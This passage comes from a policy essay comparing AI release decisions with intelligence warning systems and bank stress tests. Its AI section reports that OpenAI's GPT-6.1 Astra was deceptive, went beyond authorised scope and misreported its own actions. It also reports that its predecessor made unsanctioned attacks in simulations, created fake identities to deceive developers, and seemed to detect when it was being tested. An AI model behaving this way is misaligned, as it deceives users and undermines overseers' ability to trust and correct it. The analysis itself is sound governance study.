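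The other reading is that the policy failed, because it did not cover the risk that led Anthropic to withhold a model. Hacking was a foreseeable danger, since OpenAI already tracked it and Anthropic itself had named it among the catastrophic risks that legislators should prioritise. Anthropic can reply that its policy covers only the most extreme harms and "is not designed to be comprehensive". But it is hard to see why a policy on when to release models would leave out a risk serious enough to keep a flagship model off the market.

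Anthropic's later policy revisions support the second reading. If the company had simply overlooked cyber risk, the Mythos decision would have been a good reason to correct the policy. However, none of its revisions on 29 April, 26 May and 8 July added a cyber threshold. In the next case, its customers and the public would again have to depend on its leaders to make a good decision without being required to.

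The people who made the decision therefore succeeded where the policy failed. But this is only one decision, and the public record is bound to make discretion look more reliable than it is, because outsiders would probably never have heard about it if Anthropic had decided to release a risky model that later caused no visible harm.

OpenAI's rule did make a difference in other ways. Because its threshold covered development as well as release, OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing progress on one of its own models because of cyber concerns. The threshold also gave outsiders a definition to check OpenAI's conclusion against, although the tests matched it imperfectly. Anthropic's critics had no equivalent definition for Mythos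 Preview, and they could not tell from the policy what would have to change before a general release became acceptable.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and would go beyond what people had asked it to do without checking back for directions. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within the scope its users had authorised and one of whether it reported its own actions properly.

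In this case the indicators gave a clear signal, and OpenAI acted on it. It is much less clear which rule, if any, OpenAI acted under. In its reported statements, the company refers to a "bar" but does not say where it set the bar, which rule contains it or who made the final decision. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained the decision publicly, but she may not have made it.

These results would not have stopped the release under any capability threshold in the Preparedness Framework, because those thresholds concern what a model can do, while the two evaluations measured what it tends to do. OpenAI had made this distinction in its system card for GPT-6 Astra, which lists tests of deception and of obeying restrictions under "Alignment", not "Preparedness".

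The framework's rules on safeguards could have applied, though. OpenAI had placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity. If it rated the new version the same way, it had to show that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, including harm by a misaligned model. OpenAI lists several arguments that could support such a claim, including that the model has shown minimal signs of deception and that it reliably follows instructions. Poor results on the two evaluations would weaken both arguments. But OpenAI could also have relied on others, such as good monitoring or tight limits on what the model can access, so the framework would not necessarily have led to a refusal.

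OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o failure is a closer match. OpenAI named deception as a problem that could block a launch, and in this case it had test results as well as impressions. On 18 August 2026, it had also announced that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and that its approach had to go beyond the existing framework. OpenAI most likely applied an internal standard that had developed from these promises. The decision would then be a judgement about how strict the standard should be, since no published rule had set it in advance.

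The bar is unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell how far below it the model fell, or whether GPT-6 Astra had passed by a wide margin. The forum critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had found the same weakness in the company's standards for safeguards.

Without the decision, OpenAI would probably have put the model into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, within weeks. The UK AI Security Institute found that the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models, for example by creating fake identities to deceive software developers. Astra often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, so it may behave differently in ordinary use. Still, a successor that was more deceptive and more inclined to exceed its instructions would have been a poor choice for products with access to millions of people's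 files and accounts.

In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) agrees with OpenAI's decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. OpenAI made the decision the day before its developer conference. Some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models, and competitors could have used the delay to get ahead. Jackson expects some people to dismiss the announcement as a publicity stunt, but points to signs that investors react badly to talk of unsafe models.

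These costs make it more believable that OpenAI was acting on a real concern, but similar costs will discourage the next such decision. Jackson wants governments to be able to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. That would take the final decision away from people who profit from a launch, although officials would need access to the same evidence and would still have to decide how much deception is too much.

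OpenAI kept the same base model for later versions and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so it went only weeks without a new flagship. A developer that releases new versions this often loses fairly little by skipping one. The decision would be much harder for a company that had spent a year and most of its money on a single model.

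## Intelligence warning: indicator lists and the analyst's judgement

Intelligence services have used lists of indicators to watch for signs of attack since the late 1940s. Like AI developers, they have to decide what to do about a danger that doesn't match the list. They have made some very serious mistakes, and several official inquiries have established what people saw beforehand and why they dismissed it.

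### How analysts build and use an indicator list

Cynthia Grabo, a US government analyst from 1942 to 1980, wrote the classic account of the method as a classified textbook. *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002), a shorter public version, starts from the fact that before a state attacks, it must at least supply its forces, move or alert them, and give the order. Grabo calls a step that an enemy might take an "indicator", and evidence that the enemy is taking it an "indication".

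To build a list, analysts first work out from logic and history what any country would have to do. They then add what they know of the particular enemy's military doctrine and its actions in its latest wars and crises. They also break broad items into specific ones, so that "mobilisation" may become a dozen or more actions that people in the field can look for.

US analysts once sorted these actions by how long before an attack they would occur, but mostly gave this up because the timing varied too much. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia on the night of 20 August 1968 had been waiting at the border since early May.

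Grabo advises analysts to keep a chronology of anything unusual as reports arrive, including rumours and events they can't explain. They enter each item under the date it happened, which may be months before they heard about it. Several puzzling reports may then turn out to describe preparations that began in the same week. The chronology can include events that aren't on the indicator list. Grabo thought no other method was as useful, but it took so much work that few analysts kept one.

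The analyst then has to decide what the evidence means and persuade someone who can act on it. Grabo argues that no count of indicators can replace this judgement. She writes that ticking off items on a list "has never produced warning, and it never will". Even a major mobilisation involves only a small fraction of the items on a full list, and intelligence agencies detect only some of those. Suppose a list has 100 items, an enemy preparing to attack does 30 of them, and analysts detect ten. A large military exercise might produce the same ten. Each crisis also includes steps that nobody thought to list.

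Grabo found that the people who judged a crisis correctly were often a minority within every agency. The usual record of dissent was a footnote giving one agency's disagreement with the others, so it missed these minorities' views. The finding is a good reason to let experienced dissenters speak to decision-makers directly. It is weaker evidence that dissenters are usually right, because a fair test would also count the minorities who predicted attacks that never came.

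Grabo also thought that analysts warned too little. An analyst who predicts an attack that doesn't happen is plainly wrong, while one who fails to predict a real attack can say that the evidence was insufficient. When she asked a senior intelligence officer why nobody had called the invasion of Czechoslovakia probable, he said it was the fear of being wrong. After the invasion, many of those who had been most surprised by it worried for a long time that the Soviet Union would invade Romania too, although there was almost no sign of troops gathering at the border.

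### CRITIC messages

The United States has a formal catch-all for urgent reports. In 1957, officials found that such reports took an average of nine and a half hours to get from the field to intelligence users in Washington. The following July, the agencies began marking the most important ones "CRITIC" and sending them ahead of other traffic. According to Tidwell's declassified article *Notes on the Critic System*, this cut the average to an hour or less within a year, though the goal was ten minutes.

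The test for a CRITIC message has always been how much the information matters to national leaders. The 1958 version covered any situation that affected US security or interests so much that it "may require the immediate attention of the President". The current version is in ODNI's *Critical Information (CRITIC)*, an unclassified directive of February 2015 from the office that oversees US intelligence agencies. It covers possible threats so serious that the president and the National Security Council need to know at once. The directive lists events such as an attack on US forces or the assassination of a world leader only as examples, so an event that nobody anticipated can also qualify.

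Two further rules make it easier to send a message. An event that is minor on its own can qualify if it is closely linked to something of considerable significance. If officials doubt that the information is true or important enough, they should resolve the doubt "in favor of issuing a CRITIC". Any US official in the intelligence community can originate one. The CIA's *Handling of Critical (CRITIC) Information* (1979) had earlier given this power to any official of the US government.

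The people who report warning signs don't need to understand the whole situation. Tidwell explains that some signs of Soviet hostility were critical only in combination, and only staff in Washington could see the combination. Field officers therefore had to report each sign urgently, even though many would turn out to mean little.

This works because a false alarm does little harm. It takes up some people's time, sometimes at night, but doesn't commit anyone to mobilising an army. The system is less useful for a danger that builds slowly, because the directive concerns imminent threats, and months of small preparations may never include one event urgent enough to alert the president. It also can't ensure that leaders draw the right conclusion from what they receive.

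### The Yom Kippur War

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel at about 2 p.m. on 6 October 1973. Israeli Military Intelligence had thought this very unlikely because it assumed that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel and paralyse the Israeli air force, and that Syria would not launch an all-out attack without Egypt. This assumption became known as "the conception". In effect, analysts were waiting for Egypt to cross a single capability threshold. But Egypt had settled for a more limited attack across the Suez Canal, protected by anti-aircraft missiles, and did not need that air power.

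The Agranat Commission (1974), Israel's official inquiry, found that Military Intelligence had received numerous warnings in the days before the 1973 Yom Kippur War. The forces facing Israel were larger than ever. Analysts explained the Egyptian build-up as an exercise and the Syrian one as defensive. The Jerusalem Post's *Declassified Yom Kippur War papers reveal new insights into '73 intel units* reports an intelligence officer's testimony that one reason was a similar Egyptian build-up in May, which had come to nothing. That spring, the army had raised its readiness although the head of Military Intelligence, Eli Zeira, thought war unlikely. When no war came, Zeira's judgement looked better than the army's.

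Zeira's staff began to have doubts on 5 October but still rated the probability of war as "low" or "lower than low". At about 4.30 the next morning, after new information arrived, Zeira warned that war would begin at 6 p.m. The attack came at 2 p.m. Israel relied heavily on reservists and had to call them up in a hurry.

The commission gave three reasons for the intelligence failure. Analysts had clung to the conception, they had misread the warnings because of it, and Zeira had promised the army that he would always give enough notice to call up the reserves. The commission found no grounds for such a promise. The army had trusted the promise so completely that it had no detailed plan for holding both fronts with regular troops alone, which made a missed warning more damaging.

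The commission also found that the chief of staff, David Elazar, should have recommended a partial mobilisation at the start of that week. He did not need to be sure that Egypt would attack, because the forces across the border were ready to. The commission recommended removing Elazar, Zeira and Zeira's head of research from their posts.

Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel’s Surprise in the 1973 War* defends the conception as an ordinary working assumption of a kind everyone needs. That is fair, since analysts can't interpret troop movements without some idea of what the enemy wants. But the commission objected mainly to how rigidly the analysts held the conception. The head of research said he had been willing to reassess it from time to time, yet his department's assessments never deviated from it.

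Another problem was that Military Intelligence alone assessed intelligence for the whole government. After the war, Israel gave other agencies a larger role in analysis. Military Intelligence also set up a small unit to argue against the agency's conclusions. The unit became known as Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase meaning roughly "the opposite is likely".

### The attack of 7 October 2023

Fifty years and a day after the 1973 attack, Hamas invaded southern Israel from Gaza and killed about 1,200 people. Israel had obtained a version of the plan in 2018 and a more detailed one in May 2022. Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'*, named after the Israeli term for the plan, reports that most senior officers saw it as a guide to building up Hamas's forces and did not think Hamas was about to carry it out. The army's Southern Command had prepared for, at worst, several dozen attackers crossing at six to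 eight points, a far smaller attack than the one in the plan. Most intelligence resources went to tracking Hamas's rockets, which the General Staff considered the main threat from Gaza.

Only two or three junior non-commissioned officers insisted that Hamas could carry out the plan. One of them, known as "V", had studied Hamas's training and concluded that its forces had already practised the attack. In an email quoted by IDA, a US defence research institute, she wrote, "It is no longer a plan only on paper." The reply was, "It sounds imaginary to me." The chief of staff at the time has said that nobody told him about the plan until after the attack.

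Further signs appeared the night before. An inquiry by Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, found that Hamas operatives had activated 45 Israeli SIM cards. Staff dismissed the activations because a similar number of cards had come into use a year earlier (Michigan Public, 2025). At 4.30 a.m., the head of Shin Bet discussed the signs with his deputies, and the service sent a team south that was much too small to stop an invasion.

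Comparing a sign with the previous year is normally good practice, because it shows how often the sign appears when nothing happens. But the SIM cards meant more to someone who also knew about the plan and the training. Investigators later concluded that Hamas had come close to carrying out the plan at least twice in the two years before the attack. The seemingly quiet period that reassured analysts therefore included at least two near misses they had not recognised.

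The head of the contrarian unit warned four times in the three weeks before the attack that Hamas could soon start a confrontation, and wrote twice to all the senior decision-makers, according to a Channel 12 report cited in The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. The warnings persuaded nobody and didn't change the outcome. In the same weeks, the army set up "red teams" to question its assumptions about Hamas, but at the end of September they largely agreed with the prevailing view that Hamas's leader was not seeking escalation. Neither the unit nor the red teams could order reinforcements to the border.

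An expert panel led by retired general Sami Turgeman reviewed 25 of the army's internal inquiries. In November 2025 it concluded that the army had not lacked information, and that direct intelligence "could and should have led to an alert". Some former officers interviewed in *'Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness'* (Lappin, 2025) think the panel missed deeper problems, including the army's reliance on deterring Hamas instead of preparing to defeat it. Most of the published findings come from the organisations that failed, and their inquiries had no mandate to examine the political leadership. *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?* (Helm, 2026) reports that Israel still had no state commission of inquiry three years after the attack.

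Hindsight also affects these findings. Investigators looked for signs that pointed to the attack and had less reason to count the alarming reports from earlier years that had led to nothing. Even so, the written plan, the exercises and the repeated internal warnings were much stronger evidence than a few ambiguous signs on one night.

### Deception

An enemy who can guess what analysts are watching can hide the signs or provide an innocent explanation for them. In 1973, Egypt disguised its preparations for war as an exercise and kept the plan secret from most of its own army. Of 281 captured officers, only 18 had known two days beforehand that Egypt was going to attack, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Over 93 percent of Egyptian officers did not know about Yom Kippur*. In 2023, Hamas used protests along the border fence as cover for planting explosives, and encouraged Israel to believe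 that Hamas wanted calm.

Knowing about deception is often not enough to keep it from working. Grabo cites Barton Whaley, who studied military surprise and found that deception almost always succeeded, even against people skilled at it themselves. Ynetnews reports that in July 2022 the Israeli officer Yaron Finkelman concluded that Hamas could achieve surprise only by deception, and that he was in charge of Southern Command when Hamas used deception to surprise Israel.

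Grabo advises analysts to set aside reports of doubtful origin and draw conclusions from the reliable ones. If an enemy talks of peace while its army grows, analysts should give more weight to the army's growth. This makes sense because troops and supplies are expensive to fake. But the rule will produce false alarms whenever a country holds a large exercise or threatens force to win a concession.

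An enemy can also wait before attacking. In October 1969, US analysts saw North Vietnamese troops gathering and predicted a major offensive in Laos. They repeated the forecast for eight weeks, then dropped it because readers had begun to question it, although the analysts still believed it. They renewed the warning in mid-January, and the offensive came a month later.

### RYaN and Able Archer

Soviet intelligence made the opposite mistake in the early 1980s. In 1981, the KGB and Soviet military intelligence started a programme called RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", to detect preparations for a surprise strike by the West. Christopher Andrew and Oleg Gordievsky published many of the programme's orders in *Comrade Kryuchkov's Instructions* (1993). Gordievsky had been a KGB officer in London while secretly working for Britain.

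Officers were ordered to count lit windows at government buildings at night, follow the movements of important officials and watch for blood drives. Each indicator had some logic, since a government about to start a war would keep its staff late and stock up on blood. But civil servants also work late on budgets, and hospitals always need blood. Moscow also told its London officers to monitor the price paid to blood donors, apparently unaware that British donors are unpaid.

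Officers, including some who did not believe an attack was coming, reported what Moscow had asked for. Their superiors could then read the reports as confirmation of their fears. The KGB also had a computer model that combined about 40,000 weighted factors into a score for Soviet power, with the United States set at 100. KGB experts thought the Soviet Union would be safe from a first strike at 60, but by 1984 the score had fallen to 45. Such a precise number could make the fear of an attack look better founded, though it was not evidence that the West intended one.

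In November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in which headquarters staff practised the steps leading to the use of nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, the head of intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe, noticed this and advised his commander not to raise the alert level of US forces in response. If the commander had raised it, Soviet officers watching for preparations for war would have seen US forces actually making them.

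The US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reviewed the episode in *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret report released in 2015. It concluded that the officers involved had acted correctly but "out of instinct, not informed guidance", because nobody had told them how frightened Soviet leaders might be. Perroots later wrote that he was not sure what he would have advised if he had known more. Better information might have led him to recommend an alert, which might have made the outcome more dangerous.

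It is uncertain how much danger Perroots averted. The board thought relations between the two countries might have been on a hair trigger. The historian Simon Miles argues in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that Soviet leaders did not expect an attack and that later accounts exaggerated the risk. Either way, Perroots's decision is not a general argument for staying calm. He saw forces preparing and judged that they did not mean to attack, but Israeli analysts had made the same judgement ten years earlier and were wrong.

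### Whether warning failures can be eliminated

In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts argued that intelligence failures are inevitable. The evidence before an attack is usually ambiguous, so analysts can catch more attacks only by reacting to weaker signs, which produces more false alarms. False alarms cost money, may provoke the enemy, and make leaders more likely to ignore the next warning.

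The problem is worse because attacks are rare. Suppose analysts report every week for ten years, and an enemy is about to attack in only one of those 520 weeks. If the analysts have a 90% chance of catching the attack and raise a false alarm in 2% of the other weeks, they will raise about ten false alarms. If they warn on weaker evidence, they might have a 99% chance of catching the attack but raise a false alarm in 10% of the other weeks, or about 52 times. A leader who has heard dozens of false alarms may well ignore the correct warning.

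Betts thought the usual reforms only replaced one problem with another. Collecting more information can overwhelm analysts, and an official devil's advocate may come to seem like a ritual because everyone knows that the job is to disagree. He also argued that leaders who disregard good analysis cause many of the failures that people blame on analysts. The warnings ignored in September 2023 fit both points. Some surprises don't involve ignored evidence. Grabo found that careful analysis of the available signs did not suggest that East Germany would close the border inside Berlin in August 1961.

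One reply is that many false alarms can be worth having. A precaution is worthwhile if

chance of attack × loss the precaution would prevent > cost of the precaution

If a mobilisation would prevent a loss 50 times its own cost, any chance of attack above 2% justifies it. Leaders can act on weaker evidence if they start with cheaper steps, such as gathering more information or calling up some of the reserves. The calculation is harder when a precaution could itself provoke a war, as in 1983.

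Better evidence can also reduce both kinds of error at once. In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), Erik Dahl compared intelligence failures with attacks that intelligence helped prevent. He argued that preventing an attack requires both specific information about the plot and leaders who are willing to listen. By this standard, Israel had much of the information it needed in 2023 but lacked receptive leaders.

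Other critics think that Betts's argument excuses avoidable mistakes. Uri Bar-Joseph's *The Watchman Fell Asleep* (2005) shows that Zeira held back special means of listening to Egyptian communications in 1973 and let his superiors believe that he was using them. The trade-off between misses and false alarms did not require him to do either.

Ikani (2025) argues in *Beyond the Binary* that warnings should be placed on a spectrum, not divided into successes and failures. Zeira's warning on the morning of 6 October came far too late for an orderly mobilisation, but it let the prime minister order a full call-up before the first shots.

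These replies show that warning can improve, which Betts accepted. They don't refute his claim that some attacks will still come as a surprise. Because he believed this, he advised governments to prepare defences that would hold without any warning. Israel had neglected to do so before both attacks. In 1973 it had no detailed plan for fighting on both fronts without its reserves, and in 2023 it had only a few companies of troops on the Gaza border.

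## Bank stress tests and risks outside the model

Capital is the money that shareholders have invested in a bank, plus the profits it has kept. It absorbs losses before depositors lose anything, so a bank with enough capital can survive losses that nobody foresaw. Since the financial crisis of 2008, regulators have relied heavily on stress tests to decide how much capital is enough.

### How a stress test sets a bank's capital

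A supervisory stress test estimates how much capital a bank would lose in a hypothetical crisis. The US Federal Reserve tests banks with at least $100 billion in assets, according to American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks*.

Federal Reserve staff begin each stress test with a scenario. In the 2026 scenario, unemployment rises by nearly 5.5 percentage points to 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices fall by 39% (RegReport, *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests*, 2026). Staff then use loss models to estimate how many of each bank's borrowers would default, how much its investments would lose and how much it would still earn. The Federal Reserve (2026) estimated the banks' total losses in this scenario at more than $708 billion.

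The next step is to work out what the losses would do to each bank's capital ratio:

capital ratio = capital ÷ risk-weighted assets

Risk-weighted assets are a bank's loans and investments, with riskier ones counting for more. Suppose a bank has $12 billion of capital and $100 billion of risk-weighted assets, so its capital ratio is 12%. In the scenario it loses $7 billion on loans and investments but earns $4 billion from its other business. Its capital falls to $9 billion and its ratio to 9%, a drop of three percentage points.

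That drop determines how much capital the bank must hold in normal times. The Federal Reserve adds a year of planned dividends, say 0.5% of risk-weighted assets, to get a "stress capital buffer" of 3.5%. The buffer can't be lower than 2.5%. The bank must hold it on top of a 4.5% minimum and, if it is one of the largest banks, a surcharge, according to Particle News' *Fed sets final bank by bank capital requirements effective Oct 1*. Without the surcharge, the bank in this example needs 8% and has 12%. If it fell below 8%, it would face limits on dividends, share buybacks and executives' bonuses.

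A stress test can miss a risk at any of these steps. The scenario may leave out the shock that later occurs, the loss model may be out of date, the capital ratio may exclude some losses, or the bank may be exempt from the test.

### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

*The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, by Frame, Gerardi and Willen, calls the first American attempt to base capital requirements on a stress test "a spectacular failure". The test applied to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which by mid-2008 owned or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of American mortgages. A 1992 law created a regulator, OFHEO, and required it to check every quarter that both companies could survive ten years of bad conditions.

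OFHEO took almost a decade to build the test. When it came into force in 2002, prominent economists, including Joseph Stiglitz, said the risk of insolvency was "effectively zero" if the companies met the standard. Both companies reported more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters up to June 2008. That September the government judged them insolvent and took control of them. The Treasury eventually provided $187.5 billion.

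OFHEO based its scenario on a real disaster, the losses on loans made in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984. It estimated its default model from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated the model.

| | OFHEO's test | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in house prices, peak to trough | 11% | 18% |
| Two-year default rate, end of 2007 | About 0.5% | About 2.0% |
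| Two-year default rate, 2008 | About 0.5% | About 2.5% |
| Default risk of loans above 90% of a home's value, compared with loans below 60% | About 4 times | About 16 times by the end of 2008 |

OFHEO's model got the default rates wrong because lending had changed since the 1990s. The mild scenario wasn't the cause, since Frame and colleagues got the 0.5% forecasts by putting the actual path of house prices and interest rates into the model. Re-estimating the model each quarter with new data would have cut the errors by about half after 2006. If OFHEO had also added information such as borrowers' credit scores, the test would have shown a shortage of capital a year before the companies failed.

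If the improved test had also used the actual fall in house prices as its scenario, it would have shown the shortage by the end of 2006, but that result depends on hindsight. As the researchers say, a scenario turning out too mild doesn't prove that the test was badly designed, because holding enough capital for every imaginable crash could cost more than it was worth. OFHEO's choice to have house prices rise for the first two and a half years, when new mortgages become more likely to default, is harder to defend.

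The test also covered only mortgages the companies already had. Loans made in 2007 and 2008 caused most of the damage, so even an accurate estimate of losses on the existing loans would have given too little warning. OFHEO had considered including future business but decided that the necessary guesses were not worth the trouble.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies and their investors, failed on 10 March 2023 without ever taking the Federal Reserve's stress test. Its assets had roughly tripled, from $71 billion at the end of 2019 to $211 billion at the end of 2021. A 2018 law had eased regulation for banks with less than $250 billion, and the Federal Reserve relaxed its own rules further in 2019, as Fortune (2023) reported. Banks of Silicon Valley Bank's new size took the test only every two years, after a transition period, so it would have taken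 its first in 2024.

An earlier test would probably have missed the main problem. The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise and gain value when they fall. The Federal Reserve's main scenarios at the time described deep recessions in which rates fell or stayed low. In February 2023 the Fed added an exploratory scenario with higher rates, but it covered only the trading books of the largest banks and did not affect their capital requirements.

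Even a scenario with rising rates might not have revealed the losses. Accounting rules let banks ignore falls in the market value of bonds they intend to keep until maturity, and banks of this size could leave most other unrealised bond losses out of their regulatory capital. At the end of 2022, Silicon Valley Bank's capital ratio still looked healthy, although the bank had about $15 billion of unrealised losses on bonds it planned to keep, almost as much as its total equity.

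The bank failed when customers withdrew their money faster than it could pay. They took out more than $40 billion on 9 March, and managers expected requests for another $100 billion the next day. A test of capital over two years is a poor way to detect a run that fast. The failure cost the federal deposit insurance fund an estimated $16.1 billion, according to the inspector general's report quoted by beSpacific.

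Supervisors examine banks as well as testing them, and they had seen many of Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses. The Federal Reserve's April 2023 review, led by its vice chair for supervision, Michael Barr, counted 31 open supervisory findings at the bank when it failed. Several concerned how the bank managed its liquidity, meaning its ability to pay out cash when customers want it. The review blamed a culture in which supervisors were reluctant to be hard on managers. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) recommended guidance telling supervisors to assess future risks as well as financial indicators. That is sensible, but these supervisors had already written down many of their concerns and had not made the bank fix the problems in time.

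### Rejecting a plan that passes the numbers

The Federal Reserve could once object to a large bank's annual plan for dividends and share buybacks on qualitative grounds, even if the bank's capital stayed above every minimum in the stress test. Examiners looked at how the bank identified its risks, built its own scenarios and checked its models.

In March 2014 the Federal Reserve objected to five of 30 capital plans, four of them on qualitative grounds. The best-known of the four was from Citigroup, which had passed the numerical test. The Federal Reserve found that the bank could not reliably project losses and revenue for important parts of its global business, and that the bank's own scenarios didn't cover its full range of risks. Citigroup had to drop a planned $6.4 billion share buyback and keep its quarterly dividend at one cent instead of raising it to five.

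This penalty was well chosen because it kept capital in the bank while managers fixed the problems, and it didn't require the Federal Reserve to prove that Citigroup was about to fail. Citigroup's next plan passed in 2015. Nobody can tell whether the objection prevented any losses, because no crisis tested the bank in the meantime.

Banks complained that they couldn't tell what standard they had to meet, and a public objection embarrassed them in front of investors. The Federal Reserve stopped using the power for banks with simpler businesses in 2017, for most of the others in 2019, and for nearly all the rest after 2020. It said that large banks had become much better at planning their capital and that ordinary supervision could deal with the remaining weaknesses.

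Silicon Valley Bank gives reason for caution about that last argument, because ordinary supervision found problems there but didn't force the bank to fix them quickly. The case doesn't show that ending the power caused the failure, since a bank of its size and type would have been exempt under the 2017 change anyway.

### Capital for risks that the formulas omit

Supervisors can also leave the test as it is and require extra capital for the risks it misses. Under Pillar 1 of the Basel rules, the international standards for banks, banks calculate their capital requirements by formula. Under Pillar 2, supervisors review each bank and can require more capital for risks that the formulas leave out or underestimate, such as heavy lending to one industry, a shortfall in the staff pension fund, or bonds and loans that would lose value if interest rates rose.

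Suppose a bank has £100 billion of risk-weighted assets. Its supervisor estimates that the bank could lose £1.5 billion from a rise in interest rates and £0.5 billion from its concentration in property lending. The supervisor can then raise the bank's capital requirement by £2 billion, which is 2% of its risk-weighted assets. A more careful bank with the same loans might get a smaller increase.

OFHEO's add-on was cruder. The law required it to add 30% to the result of its stress test to cover "management and operations risk". A fixed percentage is simple and hard to negotiate down. But defaults in the crisis were four to five times what OFHEO's model predicted, so 30% would have fallen far short of covering the error, even if that had been its purpose. A tailored add-on can be larger where the danger is larger, but only if the supervisor finds the danger and is willing to argue with the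 bank about its size.

Extra capital is less useful against a bank run. It might have reassured Silicon Valley Bank's depositors, but the bank also needed cash or assets it could quickly turn into cash.

The Bank of England applies the same idea to banks' own models of trading risk. Many banks calculate "value at risk" (VaR), an estimate of the loss they should exceed only rarely, for example on one trading day in a hundred. The estimate covers only the price movements the model includes. A model might include changes in share prices but not in expected dividends, which also affect the value of options on those shares.

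The Bank's rules on "risks not in VaR" require a bank to check at least every quarter for risks that its value-at-risk (VaR) model omits. If it has enough data, it calculates a separate VaR for each material omission. Otherwise, it estimates the loss in a severe but plausible stress test and holds at least that much capital. It can't assume that a gain on one omitted risk would offset a loss on another, so a bank with a requirement of £100 million from its main model and stress losses of £8 million and £5 million on two omitted risks would need £113 million.

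These rules are unusually practical because a bank can start by holding capital against a rough estimate of a risk, and the extra cost gives it a reason to improve its model. Their weak point is that banks have a reason not to search very hard for omissions, since each one they find makes their trading more expensive. The Bank of England reviews the results and can make a bank include additional risks, but its staff can only ask about omissions they have thought of. The rules are best suited to risks that traders know about but the model leaves out.

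### Starting from failure

In a reverse stress test, a bank's managers start by describing a failure, such as the bank's capital falling below the legal minimum or other banks refusing to trade with it. They then work out which events could cause the failure, how likely those events are, and whether the bank should change something now. British regulators began requiring these tests after the 2008 crisis.

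An ordinary test of Silicon Valley Bank would have started with a recession and calculated the loan losses. A reverse test could have started with the bank unable to pay its depositors on a Friday morning. Customers could cause this by withdrawing a quarter of their deposits in a day, which is about what they did on 9 March. Managers would then have had to ask what might frighten customers that much, and the unrealised bond losses were an obvious candidate. Most deposits were also too large for federal insurance to cover in full, and many customers shared the same investors.

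A reverse stress test lets a bank look for weaknesses without first predicting which crisis is most likely. It can also reveal combinations of modest problems that a single scenario would leave out. But managers who find the exercise uncomfortable can choose a cause of failure so extreme that nobody would expect them to prepare for it. The result also doesn't automatically change the bank's capital requirement, so a supervisor has to ask what the managers did in response.

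### Guided discretion and the countercyclical buffer

Officials have to decide when to use any of these tools. "Guided discretion" makes that decision easier by giving them a rule to start from and letting them depart from it if they explain why. The best-known example in banking is the countercyclical capital buffer, which requires banks to build up extra capital during a credit boom so they can use it when the boom ends.

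The starting point is the credit gap. Officials measure lending to households and businesses as a percentage of yearly economic output, then subtract its long-term trend. If lending is 156% of output and the trend is 150%, the gap is 6 points. The Basel guide converts the gap into a buffer:

- below 2 points, the buffer is zero
- between 2 and 10 points, the buffer is 2.5% × (gap − 2) ÷ 8
- above 10 points, the buffer is 2.5%

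A gap of 6 points therefore suggests 2.5% × 4 ÷ 8, or 1.25% of risk-weighted assets.

Authorities can set a different buffer because the gap between lending and its trend is often misleading. After a long boom the trend is too high, so lending can look low for years even as new risks build up. The gap also changes too slowly to show when a crisis has begun. Officials therefore look at house prices, lending standards and other evidence as well.

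Discretion lets regulators delay raising banks' capital requirements. They normally announce an increase up to 12 months before it takes effect, so they have to act well before the danger is obvious. Banks complain about the cost at once, while the benefit may come years later or never. Intelligence analysts who hesitate to predict an attack are in a similar position.

Some evidence suggests that officials delay raising the buffer, but it is hard to interpret. When the Covid-19 pandemic began in early 2020, most countries had set the buffer at zero and so had nothing to release. The United States has never raised it above zero. In March 2019, Federal Reserve governor Lael Brainard voted to raise it and lost four to one. But American lending was then below its trend, so the guide also suggested zero. A buffer may be at zero because officials were reluctant to raise it, because the guide was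 poor, or because there was no boom.

Comparisons between countries provide better evidence. The economists Rochelle Edge and Nellie Liang found in 2020 that countries were more likely to use the buffer if their financial stability committees had stronger powers and fewer member agencies. This correlation may not be causal, because countries that worry more about financial crises may be more likely both to create stronger committees and to use the buffer. Still, if whether countries used the buffer depended only on economic conditions, the design of the committee should make little difference.

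Officials can also use discretion to be more cautious than the guide. The Bank of England raised its buffer to 2% in July 2023, although British lending was far below its trend and the guide suggested zero. It now aims for about 2% in normal times. This partly solves the problem of delay, because banks can start building the buffer before officials recognise a danger.

The Federal Reserve also uses guides to design its stress test scenarios. Unemployment normally rises by three to five percentage points in these scenarios, or by more if needed to reach 10%, so that the test doesn't become too easy when the economy is doing well. The Federal Reserve (2025) proposed adding guides for seven more domestic variables. This would make the scenarios more predictable, and the proposal's critics and supporters disagree about that predictability.

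### Publishing the test in advance

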